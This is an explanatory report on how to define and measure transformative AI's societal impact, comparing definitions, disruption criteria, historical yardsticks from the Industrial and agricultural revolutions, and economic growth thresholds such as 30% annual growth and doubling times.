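# How to measure extreme and lasting societal change from advanced AI

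## What makes a societal change extreme and lasting

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change society as much as the largest technological changes in history, and people who discuss this possibility usually compare it to either electricity or the Industrial Revolution. Electricity altered almost every part of daily life, from lighting and communication to medicine and trade. The Industrial Revolution, which economic historians date in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, began economic growth that has continued to the present. These two changes differ greatly in magnitude. To tell whether AI had matched either of them, an observer would need to know which facts about output, government, war or family life to look for, and how far they would have to depart from normal.

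People who call AI "transformative" seldom make clear what they mean, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Sundar Pichai, who as chief executive of Google called AI more profound than fire or electricity, and a 2018 White House document that described AI as already transforming American life and business.

### The early definitions of transformative AI

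Researchers began using the term "transformative AI" around 2016 as an alternative to "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence". The older terms describe what a machine can do. Most people who use the newer term define it by effects on society, because a machine could upend an economy or a war even if it lacked most human abilities.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His rough definition covers any future AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this left a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it passes any one of three tests. The first is met if AI systems could do, unaided, everything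 human scientists do in developing some other technology that later drives a transition of that size. The second is met if AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. The third is met if AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

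The wage test is the most useful of these for measurement because it contains a quantity, a date and a number. The other two were meant to clarify what counts as a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but they repeat that phrase without explaining how to recognise such a transition. But the wage test concerns what AI could do, and society might change little for years if employers left a capable system unused.

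In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe (2018) set a lower bar by considering advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He placed this category between the mundane reorganisation of industries and "revolutionary" impacts on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did so partly because researchers who look only for revolutions may miss how one starts. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. But Dafoe did not say what makes a change radical, so the middle category has no clear upper or lower limit.

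Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, defined "transformative" AI differently, by its capability. He put AI on a continuum from single-task systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to superintelligence, and called everything in between transformative. This definition is so broad that general-purpose language models already meet it, regardless of their effect on society.

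Zhang and Dafoe (2019) returned to defining the term by AI's effects in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American public opinion. Their definition, as quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, covers advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". It again uses the larger benchmark, but the quoted wording does not define "long-term" or "profound".

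These differences have caused misunderstanding. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, an earlier version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper, says that some writers meant change on the scale of electricity while others meant change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition took it to mean something far smaller, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison seem less significant. On the long-run measures he charted, the shift after the original Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

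### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion by first looking at how earlier technologies had changed society. Much of the economic literature on this subject concerns general purpose technologies, which are widely used, have many uses and lead to further innovation. They typically start with much room for improvement, and their benefits spread as people find new applications and build other inventions around them. Electricity is the standard example, but steam engines, semiconductors and computers also qualify. Horowitz puts AI in the same class, comparing it to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than a missile or a tank.

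Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern, because they have hardly any uses yet permanently changed warfare and international relations. The Industrial Revolution does not fit it either, for the opposite reason. Physical health, economic well-being and energy use all changed course together, which electricity alone did not bring about. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all these cases share practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. The definition is limited to practical irreversibility because nobody can show that a change is irreversible in principle.

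They describe two ways a technology can have such an effect. Societies may come to depend on it, as they have on electricity. Trying to abolish electricity now would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. The technology may also permanently change what people have reason to do, as nuclear weapons did for great powers. A related idea is lock-in, where earlier choices make it very hard to change course. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is still the usual layout although many people think better ones exist.

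The keyboard also shows why permanence is not enough. QWERTY has lasted about as long as electric light but has changed society very little. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two properties that come in degrees. Breadth is how many areas of life and society a change affects, and extremity is how large the change is compared with what was normal before it. They use these properties to define three levels.

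- Narrowly transformative AI has the potential to cause practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI has the potential to cause practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a key sign would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
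- Radically transformative AI meets the conditions for transformative AI and could also have effects as extreme as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It would show up as radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or as the reversal of trends that people had thought practically irreversible.

The scheme is clearly better than the single word. An economist who expects AI to resemble electricity and a forecaster who expects another Industrial Revolution can see that they are making different claims. Some of the scheme's features also matter a good deal for measurement.

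All three levels refer to potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this deliberately because nobody can be certain in advance how a given type of system will affect society. As a result, no observation of society can directly confirm or refute a system's label. A system might have the potential for radical transformation and never bring it about, because governments restrict it or firms adopt it badly. Horowitz gives a military example of how much a technology's effects depend on its use. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first saw it as a platform for planes that would spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by using it as a mobile airfield. For measurement, the levels work better as descriptions of change that has already happened, while forecasters can assess potential.

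Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also combine breadth and extremity in a single scale. In a footnote, they say that the two often go together and that they focus on such cases "for pragmatic reasons", though they allow that exceptions may exist. Their lowest level seems to contain one. They describe the effect of a technology like nuclear weapons as extreme within a narrow part of life, yet they rank it below electricity. An analyst who reads the levels as a ranking of importance would conclude that a revolution in warfare always matters less than a moderate change across the economy. That conclusion is hard to defend, and recording breadth and extremity separately would avoid it.

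Radically transformative AI, the top level, also complicates the idea of permanence, because it might undo trends that seemed practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention inequalities left by colonialism as a possible case, but add that AI might equally entrench them. Whether a trend is practically irreversible therefore depends on the technology available at the time.

AI won't necessarily move through the levels of societal change in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical change could come without smaller ones as a warning. They also find no agreement that any single technology has caused change at the highest level. Such change seems to have required clusters of inventions combined with other social factors. AI may be a kind of exception, because the term covers a cluster of techniques,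 including language processing, computer vision and robotics.

### Disruption as well as transformation

Philosophers of technology have studied this kind of change as disruption. In business studies, following Clayton Christensen, a disruptive innovation is a product that starts in a fringe market, that existing customers often consider inferior, and that eventually displaces established firms. Hopster (2021) argued in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* that this idea is too narrow for technologies that unsettle social relations, institutions and basic concepts, and proposed seven criteria for judging how socially disruptive a technology is.

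| Criterion | What it covers | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Effects on deeply held beliefs, values, norms and basic human capacities | It has no natural unit, and scorers must interpret |
| Range | How many domains feel the effects | Scorers can count, once they agree on a list of domains |
| Valence | How strongly people feel about what the technology alters | Surveys can record feelings, which may run ahead of any change |
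| Ethical salience | Moral dilemmas, value conflicts and confusion | Counts of debates partly reflect which topics ethicists find interesting |
| Uncertainty | How hard the effects are to anticipate, and how unsure people become about concepts and morals | The answer depends on who is forecasting, and hindsight shrinks it |
| Pace | How quickly the change occurs | Scorers need a start date and an end date |
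| Reversibility | How hard the change is to undo | Scorers need a judgment about the future |

Hopster treats the criteria as contributing factors. A technology need not meet all of them, but it is more disruptive the more of them it meets and the more strongly it meets them. He regards depth as a core criterion and reversibility as arguably a subsidiary one, leaves open how much weight the rest should have, and says that the list may be incomplete. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, however, treat irreversibility as central. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two papers describe different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe transformation, which is structural and may be slow, while Hopster describes disruption, a usually quick and unexpected rupture during which nobody yet knows what the new arrangement will be.

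Depth is the most valuable addition. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's heart beating after brain activity had stopped. Doctors could not say whether such patients were alive, and a medical committee proposed a new concept, brain death. A count of ventilators would not have shown this change. Some deep changes do show up in ordinary statistics. After the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s, family sizes changed, the share of women among law and medical students rose sharply, and people married later, including those who did not take the pill. An analyst can measure all of these, but other social changes in the same years may also have contributed to them.

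Valence and ethical salience are less promising as measures of the size of a change. In Hopster's own examples, the artificial womb provokes strong feelings although it has yet to change family life, while better batteries provoke almost none although batteries are everywhere. High scores on these criteria identify a technology that people ought to discuss, but an analyst who added them to a measure of change would be measuring the debate as well as the change. Hopster also calls the seven criteria interlocking and notes that irreversible changes tend to be more ethically salient, so adding up the scores would count some features twice.

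Pace can even be misleading. The agricultural revolution is one of the two standard benchmarks for radical transformation, but it took thousands of years in most regions and would score poorly on pace.

In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) redefine the concept to pick out technologies that call for ethical scrutiny because they are disruptive, such as deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. They argue that disruption makes it harder for people to know which norms apply and to act together, and that the resources for coping may be unevenly available. On their account, disruption is a burden and so counts, in a narrow sense, against the technology that causes it, though the same technology may eventually bring social and moral progress. Their definition is meant to classify technologies for ethical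 analysis, not to rank changes by magnitude, so it does not replace the older list for measurement. But it does show that the strain of a transition and the value of its outcome can have opposite signs, in which case a single figure for "impact" would hide both.

### Where a change happens and what form it takes

Much of the difficulty with these definitions comes from mixing where a change happens with what form it takes. This report uses four dimensions for where it happens: economic, political, military and social. The social dimension includes relationships, daily life, and what people know and believe. Form means the change's size, breadth, speed and duration. Dafoe's phrase mostly covers where change happens (welfare, wealth and power) and describes its form only as "radical". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say a good deal about form but leave speed to future research, noting only that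 AI might spread faster than electricity because it can build on existing information technology. Hopster's concept of depth mixes the two, since it covers both where change happens (in beliefs and norms) and how far down it reaches, which is a kind of size.

With the questions apart, three familiar technologies are easy to compare.

| Technology | Where | Size | Breadth | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
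| Electricity | All four dimensions, most visibly economic and social | Large, but short of the Industrial Revolution | Almost every area of life | Decades | Practically irreversible, because societies depend on it |
| Nuclear weapons | Military and political | Extreme within warfare | Narrow | Seven years from the discovery of fission (1938) to use in war (1945) | Practically irreversible, because the knowledge remains |
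| Floppy disk | Economic, mainly the computer industry and its customers | Large for makers of disks, slight for society | Very narrow | Years | Short, because other storage media replaced it |

The floppy disk was one of Christensen's favourite examples of disruption, and he had good grounds for calling it disruptive within its industry. But Hopster argues that it did not overturn any basic social practice, alter the nature of work or change political structures. A report that AI has "disrupted" an industry may describe a change this limited, so it is not by itself evidence of change on the scale of electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

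The sizes in the table can be compared only within a dimension. A change in destructive power and a change in income have no common unit, so "extreme" in the second row cannot be compared with "large" in the first. Breadth depends on how finely the analyst divides up life. Splitting the economy into twenty sectors, for example, makes almost any commercial technology look broader. Every entry is also an average over people. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) describes disruption as pressure on social groups to adapt, at various scales of space and time, when the abilities and resources for adapting are often unevenly distributed. A change may be extreme for clerks in one city and barely noticeable in the national figures, so anyone who fills in a table like this one should say whose lives it describes.

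### Indicators, baselines and thresholds

Words such as "large" and "decades" are precise enough for history, where the outcome is known. To detect a change while it is under way, analysts need more definite terms, chiefly indicator, baseline and threshold. An indicator is a quantity that analysts can observe and use as a sign of a change they cannot observe directly. A baseline is the level or trend they would expect without the change. A threshold is the value at which they agree to say that the change has reached a given level.

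Karnofsky's wage test shows how an indicator, a baseline and a threshold work together. The indicator is the share of world wages that goes to tasks AI could perform unaided at a similar cost. The baseline is the mix of tasks in 2016, and the threshold is one half. The baseline date must stay fixed. Suppose the world pays 100 units in wages, and AI takes over tasks worth 60 of them. Workers move to other tasks, and after some years all wages go to work that AI cannot do at a similar cost. AI has then taken over 60% of the original tasks, weighted by wages, which is above the threshold, but it can do none of the current paid tasks at that cost. An analyst who kept updating the list of tasks might therefore never record the change.

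The choice of baseline matters just as much for ordinary growth. If I is the observed value of an indicator and B is the value expected from the baseline, the proportional departure is I/B − 1. If an indicator rises from 100 to 130 in ten years, its departure from a flat baseline is 30%. If it had already been growing by 2% a year, B is about 122 and the departure is under 7%. If the earlier trend was 3% a year, B is about 134, and the indicator is below the level expected without AI.

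A baseline of this sort also separates change from dependence. Hopster gives the example of wastewater treatment, which many social practices depend on but which has not changed radically in a century. Removing it would have terrible consequences, but it currently sustains the existing order and does not disrupt it. Evidence that people rely heavily on AI would be relevant to whether a change could be undone, but it would not establish how large the change had been.

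Indicators can mislead, often by registering a change late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a pervasive rise in productivity as the sign of transformative AI, but they note that general purpose technologies often produce one only after much of the early scope for improvement is used up and many complementary inventions have arrived. A technology may therefore be in wide use before productivity figures reflect it, a pattern economists call the productivity paradox. Flat productivity during this period is weak evidence that nothing is changing. A rise in productivity may also be real but not caused by AI, so a baseline should account for other changes happening at the same time.

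Thresholds are the least developed part of existing definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attach no number to any of their levels, and "most important aspects of life" could mean three dimensions out of four or fifteen areas out of twenty. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but analysts still have to set it before they see the data. Otherwise, they can assign the same change to whichever level suits their argument.

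## Using past transformations as a yardstick

To compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, we need to know how much life changed after that revolution and how much it had usually changed before. Muehlhauser tried to estimate both in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* The study grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, but he published it as a personal project and describes the results as his own guesses.

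### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most basic to him: subjective well-being, physical health, economic well-being, social well-being (trust, relationships and community life) and what he calls empowerment, which he divided into energy, technology and political freedom. He looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He charted the measures up to 2000 CE and compared their movements before 1760 with the change after 1800. Most of the curves bend upward between 1800 and 1880, some decades after Britain began to industrialise.

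The search produced six measures, but none of subjective or social well-being, which researchers began to measure only recently. In the table below, GDP per head (output divided by population) comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998). The figures for energy and war-making capacity come from *Social Development* (Morris, 2010).

| Aspect | Measure | Before 1760 | By 2000 |
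|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth, world | About 25 to 30 years | About 66 years |
| Economic well-being | GDP per head, world, in 1990 international dollars | About 90 to 180 | 6,539 |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty, world | Nearly everyone | Much lower, after a long fall |
| Energy | Kilocalories captured per person per day, leading Western region | 20,000 to 32,000 | 230,000 |
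| Technology | War-making capacity in points, leading Western region | 0.03 to 0.35 | 250 |
| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy, world | Entered as 0% | Much higher, up from 0.69% in 1800 |

In international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries, world GDP per head was still below 200 in 1800. It reached 300 by 1850 and 679 by 1900, but most of the rise came in the 20th century.

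Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, though it is an odd measure of well-being. He reasons that a country with long-range bombers can also move passengers and cargo around the world quickly. War-making capacity is also easier to estimate, because historians know far more about past armies and weapons than about most other technology.

All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800, and he finds no other improvement or decline of similar size in recorded history. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together about 4.1%. Neither had a lasting effect even on population. He would start to worry seriously about a reverse Industrial Revolution if a catastrophe killed 15% of people within three decades, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

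### Dividing each change by its earlier range

Years, dollars and kilocalories have no common unit, so nobody can read off the table which measure changed most. One remedy is to compare multiples. Let L and H be the lowest and highest values between 1000 BCE and 1760, and P the value in 2000. The multiple is then P/H. The alternative is to divide the later change by the range within which the measure had moved before:

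scaled change = (P − H) / (H − L)

Muehlhauser makes this comparison for life expectancy, where a gain of about 36 years divided by an earlier range of about 5 years gives a ratio of roughly 7. The same calculation works for any series with dated estimates. The next table gives the ratio for four of his measures and for world population, which is not one of his. The last estimates before 1760 are for 1750 in De Long's series and 1700 in Morris's.

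| Measure | L | H | P | Multiple | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-making capacity, leading Western region | 0.03 | 0.35 | 250 | 714 | 780 |
| GDP per head, preferred series | 89 | 178 | 6,539 | 36.7 | 71.5 |
| GDP per head, without adjustment for new goods | 331 | 662 | 6,103 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| World population, millions | 50 | 720 | 6,272 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Energy capture, leading Western region | 20,000 | 32,000 | 230,000 | 7.2 | 16.5 |
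| Life expectancy | 25 | 30 | 66 | 2.2 | 7.2 |

Population grew by a larger multiple than energy capture, but energy capture had twice the scaled change. This is because population had already grown 14-fold between 1000 BCE and 1750, while energy capture had risen by only 60%. The scaled change equals the multiple minus one, times H/(H − L), so the same multiple produces a larger scaled change in a measure that used to be steadier. Life expectancy comes last by both methods. It slightly more than doubled, while income rose 37-fold, but scaling brings it almost level with population because, on these estimates, world life expectancy had moved by only about five years in more than two and a half millennia.

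The two GDP rows differ only in whether they adjust for new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Ordinary GDP estimates leave out the benefit of having these goods, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, and also published the unadjusted series. The adjustment puts income far ahead of energy capture on the scaled measure, whereas the two are practically tied without it.

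Scaling fits the idea of extremity better than multiples do, because it measures how far a change exceeds what used to be normal. But it depends heavily on the highest and lowest past values, and it treats a slow climb the same as a series of booms and collapses. It also can't be used for democracy. The dataset Muehlhauser used begins in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. The range is therefore zero and can't be used as a divisor. For extreme poverty, he drew a gently sloping line before 1820, so any range from that period would reflect his own assumption.

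The yardstick is still useful for distinguishing large claims from very large ones. A universal cure for cancer would add about 2.83 years to American life expectancy, according to an estimate he cites, and less elsewhere. That is about half the pre-industrial range and less than a tenth of the gain since. A cure that most people would call revolutionary would therefore raise life expectancy far less than the Industrial Revolution did.

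A change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution could also mean very different things, depending on the data and the calculation. If world GDP per head grew by the same multiple again from its level in 2000, it would reach about $240,000 in 1990 prices on De Long's preferred series, but only about $56,000 on the unadjusted one. Average world life expectancy would reach 102 if it rose by another 36 years, and 145 if it multiplied by 2.2 again. Some measures cannot repeat their rise. The share of people living in democracies, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so once most people live in them, the only very large change still possible is a reversal. Forecasters who expect AI to match the Industrial Revolution should therefore name the measure and say whether they mean the same absolute gain, multiple or scaled change.

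### How Morris built his index

Morris designed his index to help explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. It measures what he calls social development, roughly a society's capacity to get things done, and he insists that societies with high scores aren't necessarily morally better or happier. He scored the most developed region of the West and of the East on four traits, from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. For each trait, the society that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and all other scores are proportional to that.

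- Energy capture covers the food, fuel and raw materials each person uses in a day. The United States sets the maximum with 230,000 kilocalories. Britain's 38,000 in 1800 earns about 41 points.
- Organisation is the population of the largest city. Tokyo, with 26.4 million people, gets the full 250, and London in 1800, with 900,000, gets about 8.
- War-making capacity is a judgment about the size of forces, the range and power of their weapons, their speed and their supplies. Morris put Western capacity in 2000 at 50 times its level in 1900, and that in turn at 10 times its level in 1800, which gives scores of 5 and 0.5.
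- Information technology combines skills with equipment. Each 1% of men who are fully literate and numerate adds 0.5 points, with 0.25 for medium skills and 0.15 for basic ones. Morris adds a score for women, set as a fraction of the men's, and multiplies the sum by 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900 or 0.01 for anything earlier.

The Western scores show the result.

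| Year | Energy capture | Organisation | War-making capacity | Information technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 700 | 27.24 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 28.47 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

Recent values are much larger than earlier ones because the scale is anchored in 2000, when each of the four traits can score up to 250 points. A trait that reached 250 after growing two and a half times in the 20th century scores 100 in 1900, but one that grew fiftyfold scores only 5. The traits therefore have very unequal weights before 2000. Energy makes up 82% of the Western total in 1800, while weapons and information technology together make up less than 2%. By 2000 those two account for 55%. So the index mostly reflects energy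 use up to 1800, and two-thirds of its rise after 1900 comes from weapons and information technology, the traits that depend most on guesswork.

Even the decline of Rome is barely visible on an ordinary chart of the whole period. Between 200 and 700 CE, the largest Western city shrank from a million people to 125,000 and war-making capacity fell by roughly two-thirds, but the total score dropped by only about 14 points on a scale that runs past 900. A logarithmic chart, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, makes the decline visible.

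Morris also considered a way of scoring information technology that would have made the problem much worse. If the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information has doubled every 18 months since 1950, a score based on it that stood at 250 in 2000 would already have been at the lowest measurable value in 1970. He dismissed this as ridiculous, since the people who landed on the Moon plainly had information technology. An analyst who used computing power to measure AI's effect on society would make the same mistake, because computing power can grow a billionfold while the lives it affects change much less.

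### Weak points in the evidence

Morris can tolerate rough guesses about weapons because they hardly alter his totals, but they can greatly alter a yardstick made of ratios. He thinks war-making capacity in 1900 could as easily have been a hundredth of its level in 2000 as a fiftieth, and that the score for 1800 could be as low as 0.13. If the earlier scores shrank in proportion, both war-making figures in the table of ratios would be about four times as large. We can safely conclude that the change was enormous, but not that it was 780 times the earlier range.

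The income figures have a different weakness. De Long had no world income data for the years before 1820, so he inferred incomes from population growth. He found that between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more GDP per head, and he assumed that the same relationship held earlier. In a revised text that Equitable Growth published in 2014 under the original title, he says of this reasoning that "we can make data up out of thin air". His early income series therefore depends on his population series, and treating the flatness of both as two separate findings would count some of the evidence twice.

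Early population is also poorly known. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane concludes that the pre-1500 figures in a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which many economists use, are little more than guesses for most countries. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison, who compiled the main alternative to De Long's estimates, relied heavily on that atlas for the same period. The same document found no other attempts to estimate long-run world growth that came close to best practice, so an analyst can't switch to a better source.

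Sparse data also tend to make the past look smoother than it was, which exaggerates the scaled change. Muehlhauser drew early life expectancy as a slowly rising line, but notes that the true figures would show sharp drops during events such as the Black Death. If the world average ever fell to 20 years, the earlier range would be 10 years and the ratio would halve to 3.6. The modern gain would still be very large, but "seven times the earlier range" is probably an upper estimate.

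The poverty series is the most disputed. Human Progress' *Trends*, a page on an advocacy site, puts the share of people in extreme poverty at more than 80% two centuries ago and under 9% today. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2022) challenges the similar claim that about 90% of people were extremely poor before the 19th century, arguing that national accounts and price-adjusted exchange rates do not adequately capture whether people could get essential goods. The same objection applies to GDP per head, at least when analysts use it to judge how ordinary people lived.

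The size of the measured change also depends on the region. Morris follows the most developed region wherever it moves, so the Western line runs from Egypt and Mesopotamia through Rome to north-western Europe and finally the United States. Muehlhauser expects that a worldwide energy series would rise less steeply. In the East, energy capture in 2000 was 3.2 times its pre-industrial peak, compared with 7.2 times in the West, and the scaled change was 4.4, compared with 16.5. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the war-making scores to illustrate how radical a change like the Industrial Revolution would be, but mislabel them as a global average.

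The two missing aspects of well-being could change the picture more than any correction to the other series. People who now live in conditions like those of the pre-industrial majority report low well-being, which suggests that happiness rose along with income and health. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs. Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say which effect would be larger. In a chapter for the OECD, Rijpma has added working hours and combined measures of well-being to the historical record, but the yardstick can still show only that people became healthier, richer and more powerful, not that they became happier or closer to one another.

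Finally, Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialisation was the main cause of the changes he charts. He considers this plausible but is unsure whether it is probable. The delay of several decades could mean that industry spread slowly and took time to benefit the public, or that something else contributed. This doubt matters less for measuring how much the world changed than for comparing causes. If industrialisation caused only half of the later gain, a technology that caused all of an equally large gain would have had twice the effect. A fair comparison is between the total change in the AI era and the total change after 1800, with causes considered separately.

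### Whether farming passes the test

Muehlhauser mostly leaves out the agricultural revolution, the other standard benchmark, because it came before written records and there is little evidence on well-being. The existing estimates conflict.

Farming clearly counts as a transformation if the measure is population or energy. De Long estimates that the world's population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 50 million in 1000 BCE, and Morris estimates that energy capture in the leading Western region rose from 5,000 to 20,000 kilocalories a day. Over the same nine thousand years, De Long's estimate of GDP per head rises only from 93 to 127. By that measure farming was a minor event, although his estimate depends on assuming that extra output mostly went into feeding more people.

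The change may even have lowered quality of life. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, guesses that the average person became worse off, because settled societies brought permanent rulers, more slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. He found no clear early benefit to offset these harms. He holds this view loosely, and the physical evidence is mixed. The Equitable Growth text gives men's average height as about 69 inches before farming and 63 inches in the long agricultural era, a large fall that points to hunger and disease. Karnofsky's sources give only 63 to 66 inches before farming, which would mean little or no fall. Estimates of prehistoric life expectancy range from about 20 years, based on skeletons, to about 35, based on recent hunter-gatherers. If the lower figure is right, health may have improved slowly over the whole period, which Karnofsky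 says could change his mind.

Whether the agricultural revolution counts as one of the two standard benchmarks therefore depends on the choice of measure. This complicates the highest of the three levels in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, which is modelled on both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An analyst who wants farming to qualify has to include measures of scale, such as population and energy use, or of how people live, such as the share who are settled. Those measures could also capture an AI transformation that left most people worse off, which income and health measures alone might record as a decline or miss entirely.

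## Measuring acceleration in economic growth

Forecasters who define transformative AI numerically usually use a rate of economic growth. Statistical agencies now publish real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) every year and often every quarter, whereas estimates of income before 1800 rest on a few guesses per century. Gross world product, the worldwide total, has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which gives analysts a baseline. GDP leaves out much that matters to people, but a tenfold increase in its growth rate would be easy to detect.

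### Growth thresholds and doubling times

Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Starting from 3% a year, that means 30%. Tom Davidson's 2021 report and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) use the same figure for "explosive growth". Erdil and Besiroglu require gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it then rebounded to 95, output would have grown 36% in the rebound, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

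In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing how suddenly growth accelerates by asking whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If output grew by 12%, 16%, 20% and 30% in successive years and then by 100%, the four-year doubling would come first. If it grew by 3% a year until the 100% year, there would be no earlier four-year doubling to serve as a warning.

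Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that uses a lower threshold. One side wins if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a year, relative to its earlier peak, by the end of 2033. That side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. The 20% is not a forecast, since those betting on fast growth presumably think the chance is higher and their opponents presumably think it is lower.

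To compare these thresholds, convert each into a doubling time. If output grows at a rate g per year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual growth | Doubling time in years | Output after 15 years, starting from 1 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.6 | Recent world growth |
| 4.7% | 15.1 | 2.0 | Output doubles in 15 years |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 | The bet on US growth per head |
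| 18.9% | 4.0 | 13.5 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | Cotra, Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 100% | 1.0 | 32,768 | Christiano's one-year doubling |

The third column is there because growth rates are easy to underestimate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to estimate how much richer the world will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

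Growth thresholds measure the speed of change more than its eventual size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, world output has historically grown by about 3.5% a year, and Ian Morris has pointed out that another century at that rate would itself require profound changes. Output would become 31 times as large over that century, an increase that would take 13 years at 30% a year.

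Meeting these thresholds also doesn't establish that a change has happened or will last. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software, so a system could satisfy it while growth stayed at 3%. A single exceptional year could satisfy Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, and they deliberately allow for this. An analyst who wants evidence of a lasting acceleration would have to require several such years.

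### How output could buy more workers

Firms can spend their income on more machines, but this doesn't increase the number of people available to work. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, output less than doubles, so growth from investment alone slows down. AI that could do nearly all human work would remove this limit. Firms could buy machine workers, whose output would pay for more machine workers and for research that made all of them more productive.

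Erdil and Besiroglu write this as Y = AK^β. Y is output, K is capital (including the computers that now do people's jobs), and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The exponent β equals 1 if doubling the capital doubles output. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns, because new ideas get harder to find. The economy has increasing returns overall if

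λ/φ + β > 1

where λ describes how strongly research spending produces new ideas and φ how quickly they get harder to find. An estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, so any β above 0.68 is enough.

With increasing returns, output follows dY/dt ∝ Y^c with c above 1, so the growth rate is proportional to Y^(c − 1). If c were 1.2, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 15%. Taken literally, the equation implies that output becomes infinite in a finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu make the much weaker claim that widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they warn that this estimate applies growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

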